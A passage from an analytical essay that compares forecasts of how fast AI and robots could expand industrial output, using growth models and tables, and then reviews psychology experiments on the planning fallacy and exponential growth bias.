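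- **The need for data.** Physicists can't settle some questions without a new particle accelerator, and engineers can't know how a new alloy wears until they have used it.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, clinical trials and ordinary habits delay things that already work.
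- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and every process needs some minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back most at the start. Over time, he expects AI to find ways around many of them, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace slow animal experiments. He guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. That is five to twenty years of progress per calendar year, which is in the range of Cotra's "slow" take-off.

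The estimate starts when such an AI exists, so it is directly comparable with other forecasts that start at AGI. But like Cotra's yardstick, it measures discoveries rather than factories, so industry could lag well behind.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is mainly about risks, but it keeps to this middle position. It suggests that AI could sustain economic growth of 10–20% a year, fast enough to double the economy every four to seven years. It also predicts that AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Amodei expects AI to be capable of doing those jobs in much less than five years, but allows extra time because some companies will be slow to adopt it.

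### What the adoption figures show

AI is widely used, but not intensively. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In the last quarter of 2025, 38% of employees told Gallup that their workplace had integrated AI, about the same as in the previous quarter. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (2026) also cites a large survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research in which 80% of firms reported no effect on their productivity or employment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI's spread felt "surprisingly slow" given what was possible.

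Those employees were using models that are now a year old, so the figures are a better guide to how organisations behave than to what AI can do. The figures also don't separate factories from offices.

Software engineering is a better test because AI is furthest ahead there. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said AI now writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides the job into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering a product that someone will take responsibility for. AI has mainly reduced the work of writing the code.

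If writing the code takes no time and the other two parts stay the same, a team can finish 1.5 times as many projects. Narayanan says that in practice the other parts have expanded to fill the time saved. Mounk objected that companies built around AI from the start might need much less human judgement, and that the technology was only a few years old. Growing employment is compatible with either view, since demand for software also rises as it gets cheaper.

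### How a few remaining tasks can limit output

Economists have generalised this idea. When automation makes some tasks very cheap, output increasingly depends on the remaining tasks, which they call bottleneck tasks or weak links. These tasks matter less if a producer can replace some of them with more of the cheap work. A restaurant whose only cook is already busy can't serve more meals by adding free robot waiters, unless the waiters can do some of the food preparation.

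A constant-elasticity production function expresses this in numbers. Let A be the amount of work done on tasks that AI can automate, and H the amount done on tasks that still need people. Both equal 1 today. If the first group makes up 95% of today's costs, output Y is:

Y = (0.95A^ρ + 0.05H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At σ = 0 they can't replace each other at all, so producers need them in fixed proportions. At σ = 0.5, replacement is possible but difficult, ρ is −1, and the formula becomes:

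Y = 1 ÷ (0.95/A + 0.05/H)

Now suppose AI makes the first group of tasks free, so that A can grow without limit. The term 0.95/A approaches zero, leaving Y = H ÷ 0.05, or 20H. Output rises 20-fold even if no extra people work on the remaining 5% of tasks.

With no substitution, output equals the smaller of A and H. Unlimited automated work then adds nothing as long as H stays at 1. But the remaining tasks employed only 5% of workers, and the other 95% are now free to do them. If they all move and are equally good at the work, H and output both rise 20-fold.

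The same calculation for other elasticities shows how sensitive the result is:

| Elasticity σ | Rise in output, same workers on the remaining tasks | Rise in output, all workers on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20-fold |
| 0.25 | 2.7-fold | 54-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 0.75 | 8,000-fold | 160,000-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Nobody has measured this elasticity for an economy full of general-purpose robots. We can't determine it from past data, because engineers have never had a strong reason to redesign production around almost free labour. A factory may need people for a task only because nobody has had enough reason to remove it.

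Automated work also wouldn't become unlimited immediately, because robots take time to build. At σ = 0.5, with the same workers on the remaining tasks, 20 times as much automated work raises output about tenfold, and 100 times as much raises it 17-fold. The remaining tasks therefore slow growth gradually, long before output reaches its limit.

### One human task in twenty

Binder argues that bottleneck tasks would do little to prevent an industrial explosion. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other nineteen could do the remaining one. Binder expects that engineers would probably have automated that task too by then.

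The production function supports the figure of 20, even in the worst case of no substitution. A 20-fold expansion takes a little over four doublings. Binder's schedule allows about four years for the first doubling, two for the second and one for each after that, so the economy would reach the limit after roughly eight years. Bottleneck tasks of this size are therefore no reason to reject a forecast of the first few doublings.

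But the argument holds only if workers can move into the remaining task as quickly as production grows. If output doubles in a year and there is no substitution, the number of people doing that task has to double that year as well. That could happen if the task were carrying parts to a machine. If the task required specialists, and training could increase their number by only 20% a year, output would also grow by 20% a year, and a 20-fold expansion would take more than sixteen years.

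Moving workers to the remaining task does not shorten fixed waits such as durability tests and permit decisions. "One task in twenty" also has to mean one-twentieth of the labour. If the remaining task was one of twenty but took up a quarter of workers' time, moving all the workers to it would allow only a fourfold rise in output.

A thousandfold expansion requires automating much more of today's work. With no substitution, tasks that need people could make up no more than a thousandth of that work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, they could make up about one part in 32. Binder expects engineers to automate the last tasks in time. This is plausible, since they would have years to do it and a huge reward, but it is a prediction about technology that the growth calculation can't confirm.

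Binder also answers this by counting only physical production. Doctors, lawyers and babysitters could remain human without limiting the number of power stations. Economists usually forecast GDP, which includes those services. In the example with σ at 0.5 and a hundredfold rise in automated work, total output rises only 17-fold, and the automated tasks' share of spending falls from 95% to 16% because they become much cheaper. A modest GDP forecast can therefore be consistent with much faster growth in physical production.

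### What economists expect

The best-known low estimate, now mainly of historical interest, comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. By his estimates, about 20% of tasks were open to AI, and companies could profitably automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying 4.6% by an average cost saving of about 14% gives 0.66%. Binder objects that a Nobel laureate's widely cited estimate of about 1% of GDP essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities for a decade. Acemoglu's method is sound for small changes, but it wasn't designed to predict what happens once AI can do most work.

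Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti allow for much more automation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They use American data to estimate how automation contributed to past growth, and find that its main benefit came from replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines. They also build a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. In the model, growth accelerates over the next 75 years, but slowly at first. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. Growth is slow to accelerate because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, which makes the tasks still done by people weak links that limit the gains from automating the others.

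This is a serious argument against expecting explosive growth from partial automation. It doesn't contradict Binder's growth rates, which are for an economy where machines can do all the work production needs from the first day. Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on history, so their result depends on AI not taking over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), the share of tasks AI can do depends on how much computing power investment has bought and how efficiently algorithms use it. The model includes bottleneck tasks and the cost of expanding investment quickly, but automation can still advance much faster than it has in the past. At the default settings, economic growth reaches double digits before AI has automated every task. Full automation is a result of the model, not a starting assumption, but it depends on an assumption about how much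 computing power full automation requires, which nobody knows.

Economists as a group remain closer to Jones and Tonetti. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists what they would expect if AI progressed very rapidly, and their typical forecast for annual US growth was still in the low single digits. They were forecasting GDP in a world with laws, slow companies and human services, and rapid AI progress doesn't guarantee robots that can do every job in a mine or a steelworks.

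## The forecasts on one clock

The forecasts start and end at different events, so comparing their lengths directly is misleading. In the table below, "frozen technology" means that production methods stay as they are today, and "implied" marks a doubling time that follows from a source's other figures.

| Forecast | Start | End | Length | Doubling time | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Superintelligence, end of 2027 | A million robots a month | 1 year | About a year or less | Superintelligence |
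| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Superintelligence, April 2028 | A million robots a month | 2–3 months | About a year or less | Superintelligence |
| Davidson and Hadshar | AI controls robots as well as people control their bodies | Twice as many robots | About 1 year | About 1 year, then shorter | Abundant AI labour, today's physical technology at first |
| Binder | Full automation | Twice today's energy output | 2.4–4.3 years | 1–1.3 years in the long run | Full automation, frozen technology |
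| Denain and Rivière | Robots can do most manual work | 5–10 million humanoids a year | 3 years | 6–8 months (implied) | Capable robots, human managers |
| *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* | Automated AI research | 1,000 times today's computing production | 16–18 years | 1 year | Full automation, superintelligence only late |
| Lee | First robot with all the abilities of a human body | 100 million to a billion robots | 10–20 years | 4–9 months (implied) | None of the three |
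| Cotra | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Probably under 10 years | Not given | Much more intelligent AI |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Today's AI | Large economic effects | Decades | Not given | Gradual adoption, no superintelligence |

The two endings of *AI 2027* differ on how long it takes to get from superintelligence to making a million robots a month. In the slowdown ending, the company rebuilds its AI so that people can check its reasoning, and superintelligence arrives about four months later than in the race ending. Yet robot production is on course to reach a million a month by mid-2028, half a year sooner than in the race ending. The company begins by buying a tenth of America's car plants, which might make 100,000 robots a month. At that rate, making a million a month would take the equivalent of every car plant in the country.

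In *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on scenario co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, AI has automated most of the economy by about 2029. This end point measures the share of work AI does rather than the size of industry. In the scenario's slowdown ending, there are still too few robots in May 2028 to take everyone's job, so automation on this schedule would have to come largely from office work.

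### Four parts of a forecast

The time from AGI to a much larger industry depends on the wait for capable robots, the conversion period, and the number and length of the doublings. A dash means the source gives no value.

| Forecast | Wait for capable robots | Conversion period | Number of doublings | Length of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A few months | Up to a year | – | About a year or less |
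| Davidson and Hadshar | – | – | 1, with room for about 30 | 1 year, halving after every 1–5 doublings |
| Binder | – | Part of the first three doublings | 3 in the model | 2.4–4.3 years, falling to 1–1.3 |
| Denain and Rivière | – | Most of a year | About 5 (implied) | 6–8 months, averaged over three years |
| *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* | 2–3 years | 3–5 years | 10 | 1 year |
| Lee | Long, but no figure | – | 27–30 from a single robot (implied) | 4–9 months (implied) |
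| Cotra | – | At most about 2 years, within the AI industry | – | – |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | – | Decades | – | – |

Only *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* has a value in every column, which is one reason its forecast sounds so slow. The other headline figures don't cover the columns marked with a dash, so taking one of them as a complete forecast means counting those columns as zero.

Adding up the columns can also overstate the total, because the stages overlap. Companies are already building robot factories while they wait for better robots, and some of today's industry will have converted before those better robots arrive.

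### From eight times to a thousand times

Binder's model follows the economy until energy output reaches eight times today's level. That takes 4.9 years after full automation if equipment runs round the clock, and 7.7 years if companies use it as they do today. Reaching eight times today's level takes three doublings, and seven more would bring output to 1,024 times today's level.

By then the economy has nearly reached the mix of industries that grows fastest, so the remaining doublings can use the model's long-run growth rates of 0.71 and 0.53 a year:

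- Round the clock: 4.9 + 7 × (0.693 ÷ 0.71) = 4.9 + 6.8 = 11.7 years
- Equipment used as today: 7.7 + 7 × (0.693 ÷ 0.53) = 7.7 + 9.2 = 16.9 years

The same model therefore gives forecasts of two and a half years for the first doubling with round-the-clock operation, and seventeen years for a thousandfold expansion at today's working hours. The seventeen-year forecast describes an economy that doubles about every sixteen months once growth is under way, though it can sound sceptical.

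These totals leave out construction delays and any growth in consumption. With an average delay of half a year, the round-the-clock economy reaches four times today's energy output after 6.0 years instead of 3.8. If it then grows at 0.58 a year, the rate that *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives for delays of that length, the remaining eight doublings bring the total to about 16 years.

If people also consume half of what the economy makes, output takes longer to quadruple, 6.6 years. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. If the remaining eight doublings happened at that rate, the thousandfold expansion would take about 20 years in total. The model's second doubling takes 2.3 years, and if every later doubling took that long, the total would be 25 years.

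A thousandfold expansion, or about ten doublings, may also need more energy than solar power on land can supply. The world now uses about 18 terawatts. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that covering all the Earth's land with solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, enough for eight doublings of world energy use but not nine. To go further, industry would have to get more output from each unit of energy or find power elsewhere, such as at sea or in space. The last two doublings are therefore much more speculative than the first few.

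Binder doesn't extend the frozen-technology model this far, and expects the assumption that technology stays fixed to fail within a few doublings, when AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones. The thousandfold figure is best used as a common end point for comparing forecasts.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from Binder's results without construction delays or extra consumption. The lower number in each range is for round-the-clock operation and the higher one for today's working hours.

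| Change | Years to first doubling | Years to a thousandfold expansion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4–4.3 | 12–17 |
| Last seven doublings take two years each | 2.4–4.3 | 19–22 |
| Five-year wait for capable robots | 7.4–9.3 | 17–22 |
| Last seven doublings take eight months each | 2.4–4.3 | 10–12 |
| Last seven doublings take four months each | 2.4–4.3 | 7–10 |
| Five-year wait and two-year doublings | 7.4–9.3 | 24–27 |

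Which assumption matters most depends on where the forecast ends. A five-year wait roughly doubles or triples the time to the first doubling, but lengthens the time to a thousandfold expansion by less than half. Slower doublings matter more for the longer forecast. If each of the last seven doublings takes an extra year, the thousandfold expansion comes seven years later, while the first doubling comes no later.

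The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a range of four to eight months for production redesigned around robots. In the table, the redesign arrives after output has already grown eightfold. Even if the last seven doublings took no time, the total would still be at least 4.9 years. For a shorter total, better technology would have to speed up the early years as well.

Energy is the slowest of the important industries to expand. According to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the power industry takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself with today's solar panels. An economy that ran entirely on such panels could double at most once every 17 months, a continuous growth rate of 0.48 a year.

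Much of a solar panel's material is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder instead designs a system to last one year, with thin panels, light wiring and batteries. The system could double every ten days to a month, counting the factories that make it and the time materials spend in transit. The design needs decades of engineering progress and a new type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale.

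But a power supply that can double in weeks isn't enough to make the whole economy double that fast. When Binder makes energy free in a model that keeps other industries as they are today, the maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools become the limit. Seven doublings would then take 3.2 years instead of 4.2. For the economy to double in weeks, robots, chips and machinery would need similar improvements, and their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse.

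### Forecasts that agree once they share a clock

The forecasts disagree less when they cover the same start and end points. Once capable robots exist, *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* allows three to five years for conversion and ten for the doublings. The total of 13 to 15 years falls within Binder's range of 12 to 17. The conversion period also resembles Binder's first doubling, because both end roughly when new robot-run industry produces as much as the old economy did.

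The match is only partly independent evidence, because Nesov assumes the one-year doubling time. The two conversion periods do rest on different evidence, Nesov's on the recent growth of the computing industry and Binder's on input-output tables.

Davidson and Hadshar's one-year doubling is also compatible with Binder's slower start, because they count robots, which are very few at first, while Binder counts energy, which starts out large.

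Lee's and Binder's robot forecasts are fairly close, although Lee sounds far more sceptical. With round-the-clock operation, Binder's model reaches hundreds of millions of robots by the eighth year. Lee estimates that reaching a similar number would take 10 to 20 years from a single working prototype. If turning that prototype into a cheap, reliable product took three or four years, the lower half of Lee's range would fit Binder's model.

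### Disagreements that remain

The remaining disputes concern the columns that most forecasts leave blank. How soon industry gets capable robots depends on how well they handle unfamiliar work. Epoch AI reports that most demonstrations show robots trained for specific tasks and settings, and that robots rarely transfer their skills to new ones. It considers this the main obstacle to wider use.

Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people. Epoch points out that robots can make up for some of this by working 20 hours a day. At those speeds, a robot that did so every day of the year would do the work of 0.4 to 1.2 full-time workers. Davidson and Hadshar assume it would do the work of six when they estimate how soon a robot pays for itself.

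Slow robots wouldn't necessarily delay the start, because a factory could use more of them, but they would make labour more expensive, which would lengthen each doubling. If robot and computing costs were ten times as high, seven doublings at the round-the-clock rate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* would take 10.5 years instead of about six. Poor transfer is more serious, because adding robots doesn't help with a task that none of them can learn.

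How quickly companies would adopt AI is a separate dispute. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes sceptics as expecting obstacles both to AI progress, such as limited computing power, and to automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. If both kinds of obstacle are strong, AI improves a little and automates a little more of the economy, the proceeds fund further improvement, and AI takes off gradually over decades. None of the growth models above can rule this out, because they all start after companies have become able to automate, and Binder's starts after they have finished automating.

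The forecasters also disagree about how much superintelligence would shorten physical delays. The notes to *AI 2027* cite a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. Kokotajlo and his co-authors discount the remark heavily and say they would otherwise have forecast much faster growth.

Binder's figures show roughly how much faster building would help. With round-the-clock operation, the first doubling takes 5.6 years if new capital starts work after an average delay of one year, and 2.4 years if there is no delay. The effect on later doublings is smaller. Removing an average delay of one year for buildings and three months for equipment raises the long-run growth rate from 0.57 to 0.79 a year, which shortens each doubling from 15 months to between 10 and 11.

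Much of today's construction time goes on permits, queues and coordination. A superintelligent manager could save a lot of that time if governments allowed it, though it couldn't remove the physical delays. Through faster building alone, superintelligence could therefore bring the first doubling forward by up to about three years. To make a similar difference to a thousandfold expansion, it would need to keep saving time on every doubling, which depends more on inventing better machines than on managing construction.

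## Experiments on misjudging time and growth

Amara's law is technologists' name for the saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. People who expect a slow transformation can cite the first half against a forecast of two to four years, while those who expect an industrial explosion can cite the second half against people who think growth will stay ordinary.

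### Where the saying comes from

In 1965, the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider described as "a modern maxim" the idea that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten, according to Futility Closet's *Amara's Law*, which dates Roy Amara's version to 1978. Amara ran the Institute for the Future, a think tank, and nobody seems to know when he first said it. Paul Saffo, who worked for him, guessed that he first said it in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. Saffo's note, published in Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, added that vaguer versions go back to the early 1900s, and that Amara thought of it as an observation and was uncomfortable having a law named after him. Bill Gates's version, which compares the next two years with the next ten, comes from the afterword to the 1996 edition of *The Road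 Ahead*, according to the quotations site WIST (2023).

These versions differ on how long the short run is. Amara's gives no length. Licklider and Gates treat ten years as the long run, but Ridley guesses that people expect too much of an invention in its first ten years, get it about right at fifteen, and expect too little over twenty. So a ten-year forecast of AI's effects is probably too low if Gates is right and too high if Ridley is.

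The saying also doesn't explain why people make these errors. The economist Shane Greenstein suggested a cause for each half in Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, published in June 2026. In the short run, inventors overlook friction. Their product has to get through purchasing departments, compatibility checks, staff training and users' existing habits. The company VideaHealth, for example, built software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists were won over by a coloured overlay they could show to patients, who often left with a diagnosis but no treatment. VideaHealth learned this only by working with dentists.

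In the long run, people overcome the friction, and many small changes build on one another. After the file-sharing service Napster, digital music looked like a source of lawsuits and falling revenue. Over the next two decades, licensing deals, phones and subscriptions combined into streaming, which no single company had planned. Greenstein attributes both errors to studying a technology while neglecting the economy around it.

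This account is plausible, but it relies on examples of technologies that eventually succeeded. A technology that failed would have been overestimated in the long run too. Greenstein also attributes long-run underestimates to unexpected combinations of changes, which is different from misjudging compound growth. Psychologists have studied a more specific error for each half of the saying, though not to test the saying itself.

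### Predicting when work will be finished

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own projects to finish sooner than similar projects have. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, attributed it to an "internal approach", in which people think through the parts of their own project and ignore how long similar ones took. A building finishes on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or unusual storms. Each is unlikely, so the planner tends to ignore it. But if there are ten possible independent delays, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Adding some extra time rarely fixes the problem, because people stay too close to their original date.

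Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this on 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses. An interviewer asked each student to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit, and when they would expect to submit if everything went as well or as badly as possible.

| Prediction | Average wait | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
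| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Most accurate prediction | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |
| Actual result | 55.5 days | – |

The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true error was larger. The predictions were still informative, since students who predicted later dates generally finished later.

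The same team found a similar error in everyday tasks. Students expected to finish coursework in 5.8 days but took 10.7, and expected to finish chores such as fixing a bicycle in 5.0 days but took 9.2. On average they were 74% sure of finishing their coursework by the date they predicted, but only 37% did. When other students thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about what might go wrong. The error in that experiment was only about a day, perhaps because the students had to state their deadline before predicting.

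Reminding students of their past assignments had no effect on their optimism. It disappeared only when they also had to use that experience to describe how they might finish the new task at their usual time. Even then, their typical error was no smaller, because as many predictions were now too late as too early.

People judging someone else's work made the opposite mistake and overestimated how long it would take. Buehler and colleagues asked 123 students to predict when another student would finish a computer assignment. The students doing the assignment expected to take 5.5 days, the observers expected them to take 8.5, and they actually took 6.8. Observers who saw only the other student's plans predicted 8.0 days, while those who saw only that student's past completion times predicted 8.8, though a gap that small could be chance.

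Few people who forecast how AI will change industry will do the work themselves. These independent forecasters are closer to the observers, who were too pessimistic, than to the students predicting when they would finish their theses. Elon Musk is in the students' position when he sets targets for Tesla's robots. An outsider who spends months imagining how a robot economy would be built may also start to think like a planner.

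Later research has found the planning fallacy well beyond student coursework. *Backward planning*, a paper on ways to reduce it, lists studies of personal, academic and work-related tasks. In a 1970 study cited by Kahneman and Tversky and by Buehler and colleagues, professional engineers consistently underestimated how long power station repairs would take. Working in a group doesn't seem to help. Jarrett (2005), in *Is your time always running out?*, describes two studies of business students in which groups were even more optimistic than individuals.

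The errors in these experiments are too small to explain the gap between the AI forecasts. The theses took 1.6 times as long as predicted and the coursework 1.8 times. If forecasts of two to four years were wrong by the same proportions, the transformation would take about three to seven years. The observers' predictions were 25% too long, and correcting the same error would shorten ten to twenty years to eight to sixteen. Student assignments are a poor guide to the size of errors about the world economy, but in these experiments the bias was real and still too small to turn one forecast into the other.

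### Estimating compound growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a compounding quantity becomes. In the best-known early experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people five yearly values of an invented pollution index that was growing about 2.7-fold a year. After five more years at that rate, the index would have reached about 22,000, but nine out of ten participants guessed less than half of that.

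Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, described the error with a model. If a series grows at a continuous rate *b*, people extend it as though the rate were *βb*, where *β* is typically below 0.2. Suppose the number of robots doubled every year. Someone with a *β* of 0.2 would project a doubling every five years, and so would predict four times as many robots after ten years instead of about a thousand times as many. As the title indicates, having more data points didn't improve people's extrapolations.

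In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found that people made considerably smaller errors with decreasing series than with increasing ones. This suggests that people may follow a falling robot price more easily than a rising robot population, even if both change at the same rate.

The "correct" answer in the pollution experiment assumes that growth continues unchanged, but real pollution couldn't keep growing 2.7-fold a year for long. Someone who expected it to slow down might have given a low answer for a good reason.

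Other researchers avoided this problem by telling people the growth rate. In *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth*, Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009) asked how much national income would rise in 25 years if the economy grew 5% a year. The answer is 239%, because 1.05²⁵ is about 3.39. Without compounding, the rise would be only 125%. Around nine in ten participants guessed too low, according to figures quoted by Econlib (2009).

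Experts also underestimated growth in these experiments, though by less than laypeople. Christandl and Fetchenhauer found that paying people for accuracy made no difference. The research protocol *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites studies that found the bias even in people with advanced mathematical education. It also quotes the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, who defined the bias as a "pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". Their 2009 work linked the bias to households' financial decisions.

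The word "intuitively" matters because anyone with a calculator can get the right answer. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) gave 459 Swiss university students a scenario in which 974 people had an infection, and asked them not to use calculators. At the given growth rate, cases would reach about a million in 30 days. Some students had to estimate the number of cases after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million. Half the students saw the growth rate as a daily percentage, and half saw the same rate as a doubling time.

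| Growth described as | Typical guess for cases after 30 days | Guessed too few cases | Typical guess for time to a million | Guessed too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 15,000 | 90% | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 256,000 | 67% | 30 days | 21% |

The median guess was far too low when students estimated the number of cases, but exactly right when they estimated the time.

Part of the reason is that misjudging the growth rate affects estimates of time much less than estimates of quantity. A student who mistook growth of 26% a day for 13% would expect about 38,000 cases after 30 days, which is 1/26 of the true number. The same student would expect cases to reach a million in 57 days, less than twice the true time.

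Most forecasts of an industrial explosion use doubling times and give the number of years until some event. Schonger and Sele found the least bias when growth was presented this way. The bias should be stronger when someone estimates how large industry will be in 2045, or dismisses a thousandfold expansion because it sounds absurd.

### How the two errors can cross

A single forecast can be too high at first and too low later. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every two years, but a forecaster expects it to grow by 1 every year.

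| Year | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 32 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,024 |

The forecast is too high for a little over five years, then too low by a growing margin. The forecaster expects the first doubling after one year instead of two, and a thousandfold increase after about a thousand years instead of twenty.

This pattern requires both errors. A forecaster who correctly estimated 41% growth in the first year, then added that same amount every year, would predict 1.8 in year 2 and 5.1 in year 10, and would never overestimate the quantity. Exponential growth bias therefore explains only the second half of Amara's law. The early overestimate needs another cause, such as the planning fallacy or the friction that Greenstein describes.

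The example also shows why the short run in the saying has no fixed length. The forecast would be too high for only one year if the quantity doubled every year, but for more than sixteen years if it doubled every four. Deciding whether a ten-year forecast falls in the short run or the long run therefore requires knowing how fast industry will grow, which is what the forecasters disagree about.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked American participants early in the pandemic to estimate the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in something close to a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Participants were recalling recent days rather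 than forecasting, so the study tested how people picture growth.

The error was fairly easy to reduce. In another of the study's experiments, all participants learned that cases were doubling every three days and estimated what the total would be after 15 days. Participants who had to work it out in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered straight away. Several of the AI forecasts also write out each doubling, which probably reduces the same error.

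### Using the biases against a forecast

A sceptic can use the planning fallacy against *AI 2027*, which describes the robot build-up step by step, much as the students described their plans. It leaves out the hundreds of things that could go wrong, such as a strike at a motor supplier. But Kokotajlo's comparison with American factories in the Second World War already includes such delays, so it is what Kahneman and Tversky called an external approach. The remaining dispute is over whether the war is a good comparison and whether superintelligence could work five times faster, which experiments on students can't settle.

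People who expect fast growth may be right that a sceptic who looks at a few thousand clumsy robots and can't imagine a billion doesn't understand compounding. But the more careful slow forecasts account for it. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* explicitly counts ten doublings of a year each, and its timeline is long partly because it assumes AI will learn slowly. Jones and Tonetti's model includes accelerating growth, but the tasks that still need people limit it. These assumptions could be wrong even if nobody has misunderstood exponential growth.

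The charge of bias also assumes that growth will be exponential. In the experiments, the researchers chose the growth rate, so they knew the right answer. In industry, growth can slow because of a shortage of gears, power or customers. For such reasons, Epoch AI's researchers declined to extend the recent six-month doubling time for humanoids to 2031. A participant in the pollution experiment who likewise declined to extend the growth rate would have appeared biased.

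Forecasters may already have corrected for a bias. Davidson and Hadshar, for example, lengthened one estimate from five months to between one and two years to allow for building factories. A reader who then doubled that estimate to allow for the planning fallacy might correct the same error twice.

Kahneman and Tversky suggested a better remedy than adding a fixed allowance. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds its average outcome, and moves the original estimate towards that average. The less predictable the outcome, the further the estimate should move. Suppose a forecaster's own estimate is three years and past transformations took an average of thirty. If the forecaster gives the two equal weight, the corrected estimate is 16.5 years. If the past average were ten years instead, the corrected estimate would be 6.5 years.

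In this example, the choice of reference class makes a ten-year difference, and there is no agreed class for machines that can do all human work. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that long-term forecasts always lack directly relevant past results, and that nobody had systematically evaluated their own procedure. The LessWrong post *Planning Fallacy* strongly recommends asking how long similar projects took, but only for work that is broadly similar to past projects.

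### Multiplying many uncertain steps

Trying too hard to avoid the planning fallacy can lead to the opposite error. A forecaster lists every step that has to go right, gives each a probability and multiplies them. With enough steps, almost any outcome looks nearly impossible. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have a combined chance of 11%, which falls to 0.6% if each step has a 60% chance.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used this method in an essay for a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and required it to be in use on a large scale by 2043. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

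| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies make good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
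| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't prevent it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by then at between about 10% and 45%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a framework multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They named two mistakes that would make their result too low, and argued that they had avoided both. One is overlooking alternative ways to complete a step. If there were three independent ways to automate a factory, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 66%. Counting only one of them would give 30%, less than half the correct figure.

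The other mistake is to judge each step as if the earlier ones hadn't happened. Suppose ten steps all depend on how good AI becomes, and there is an even chance that it becomes very good. Each step has a 90% chance of success if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. That makes each step's overall chance 50%, and multiplying the ten chances together gives 0.1%. The true chance that all ten succeed is about 17%, because success at one step is a sign that AI is good enough for the rest. This matters a lot for an industrial explosion, since the AI that completes one step could help with the next.

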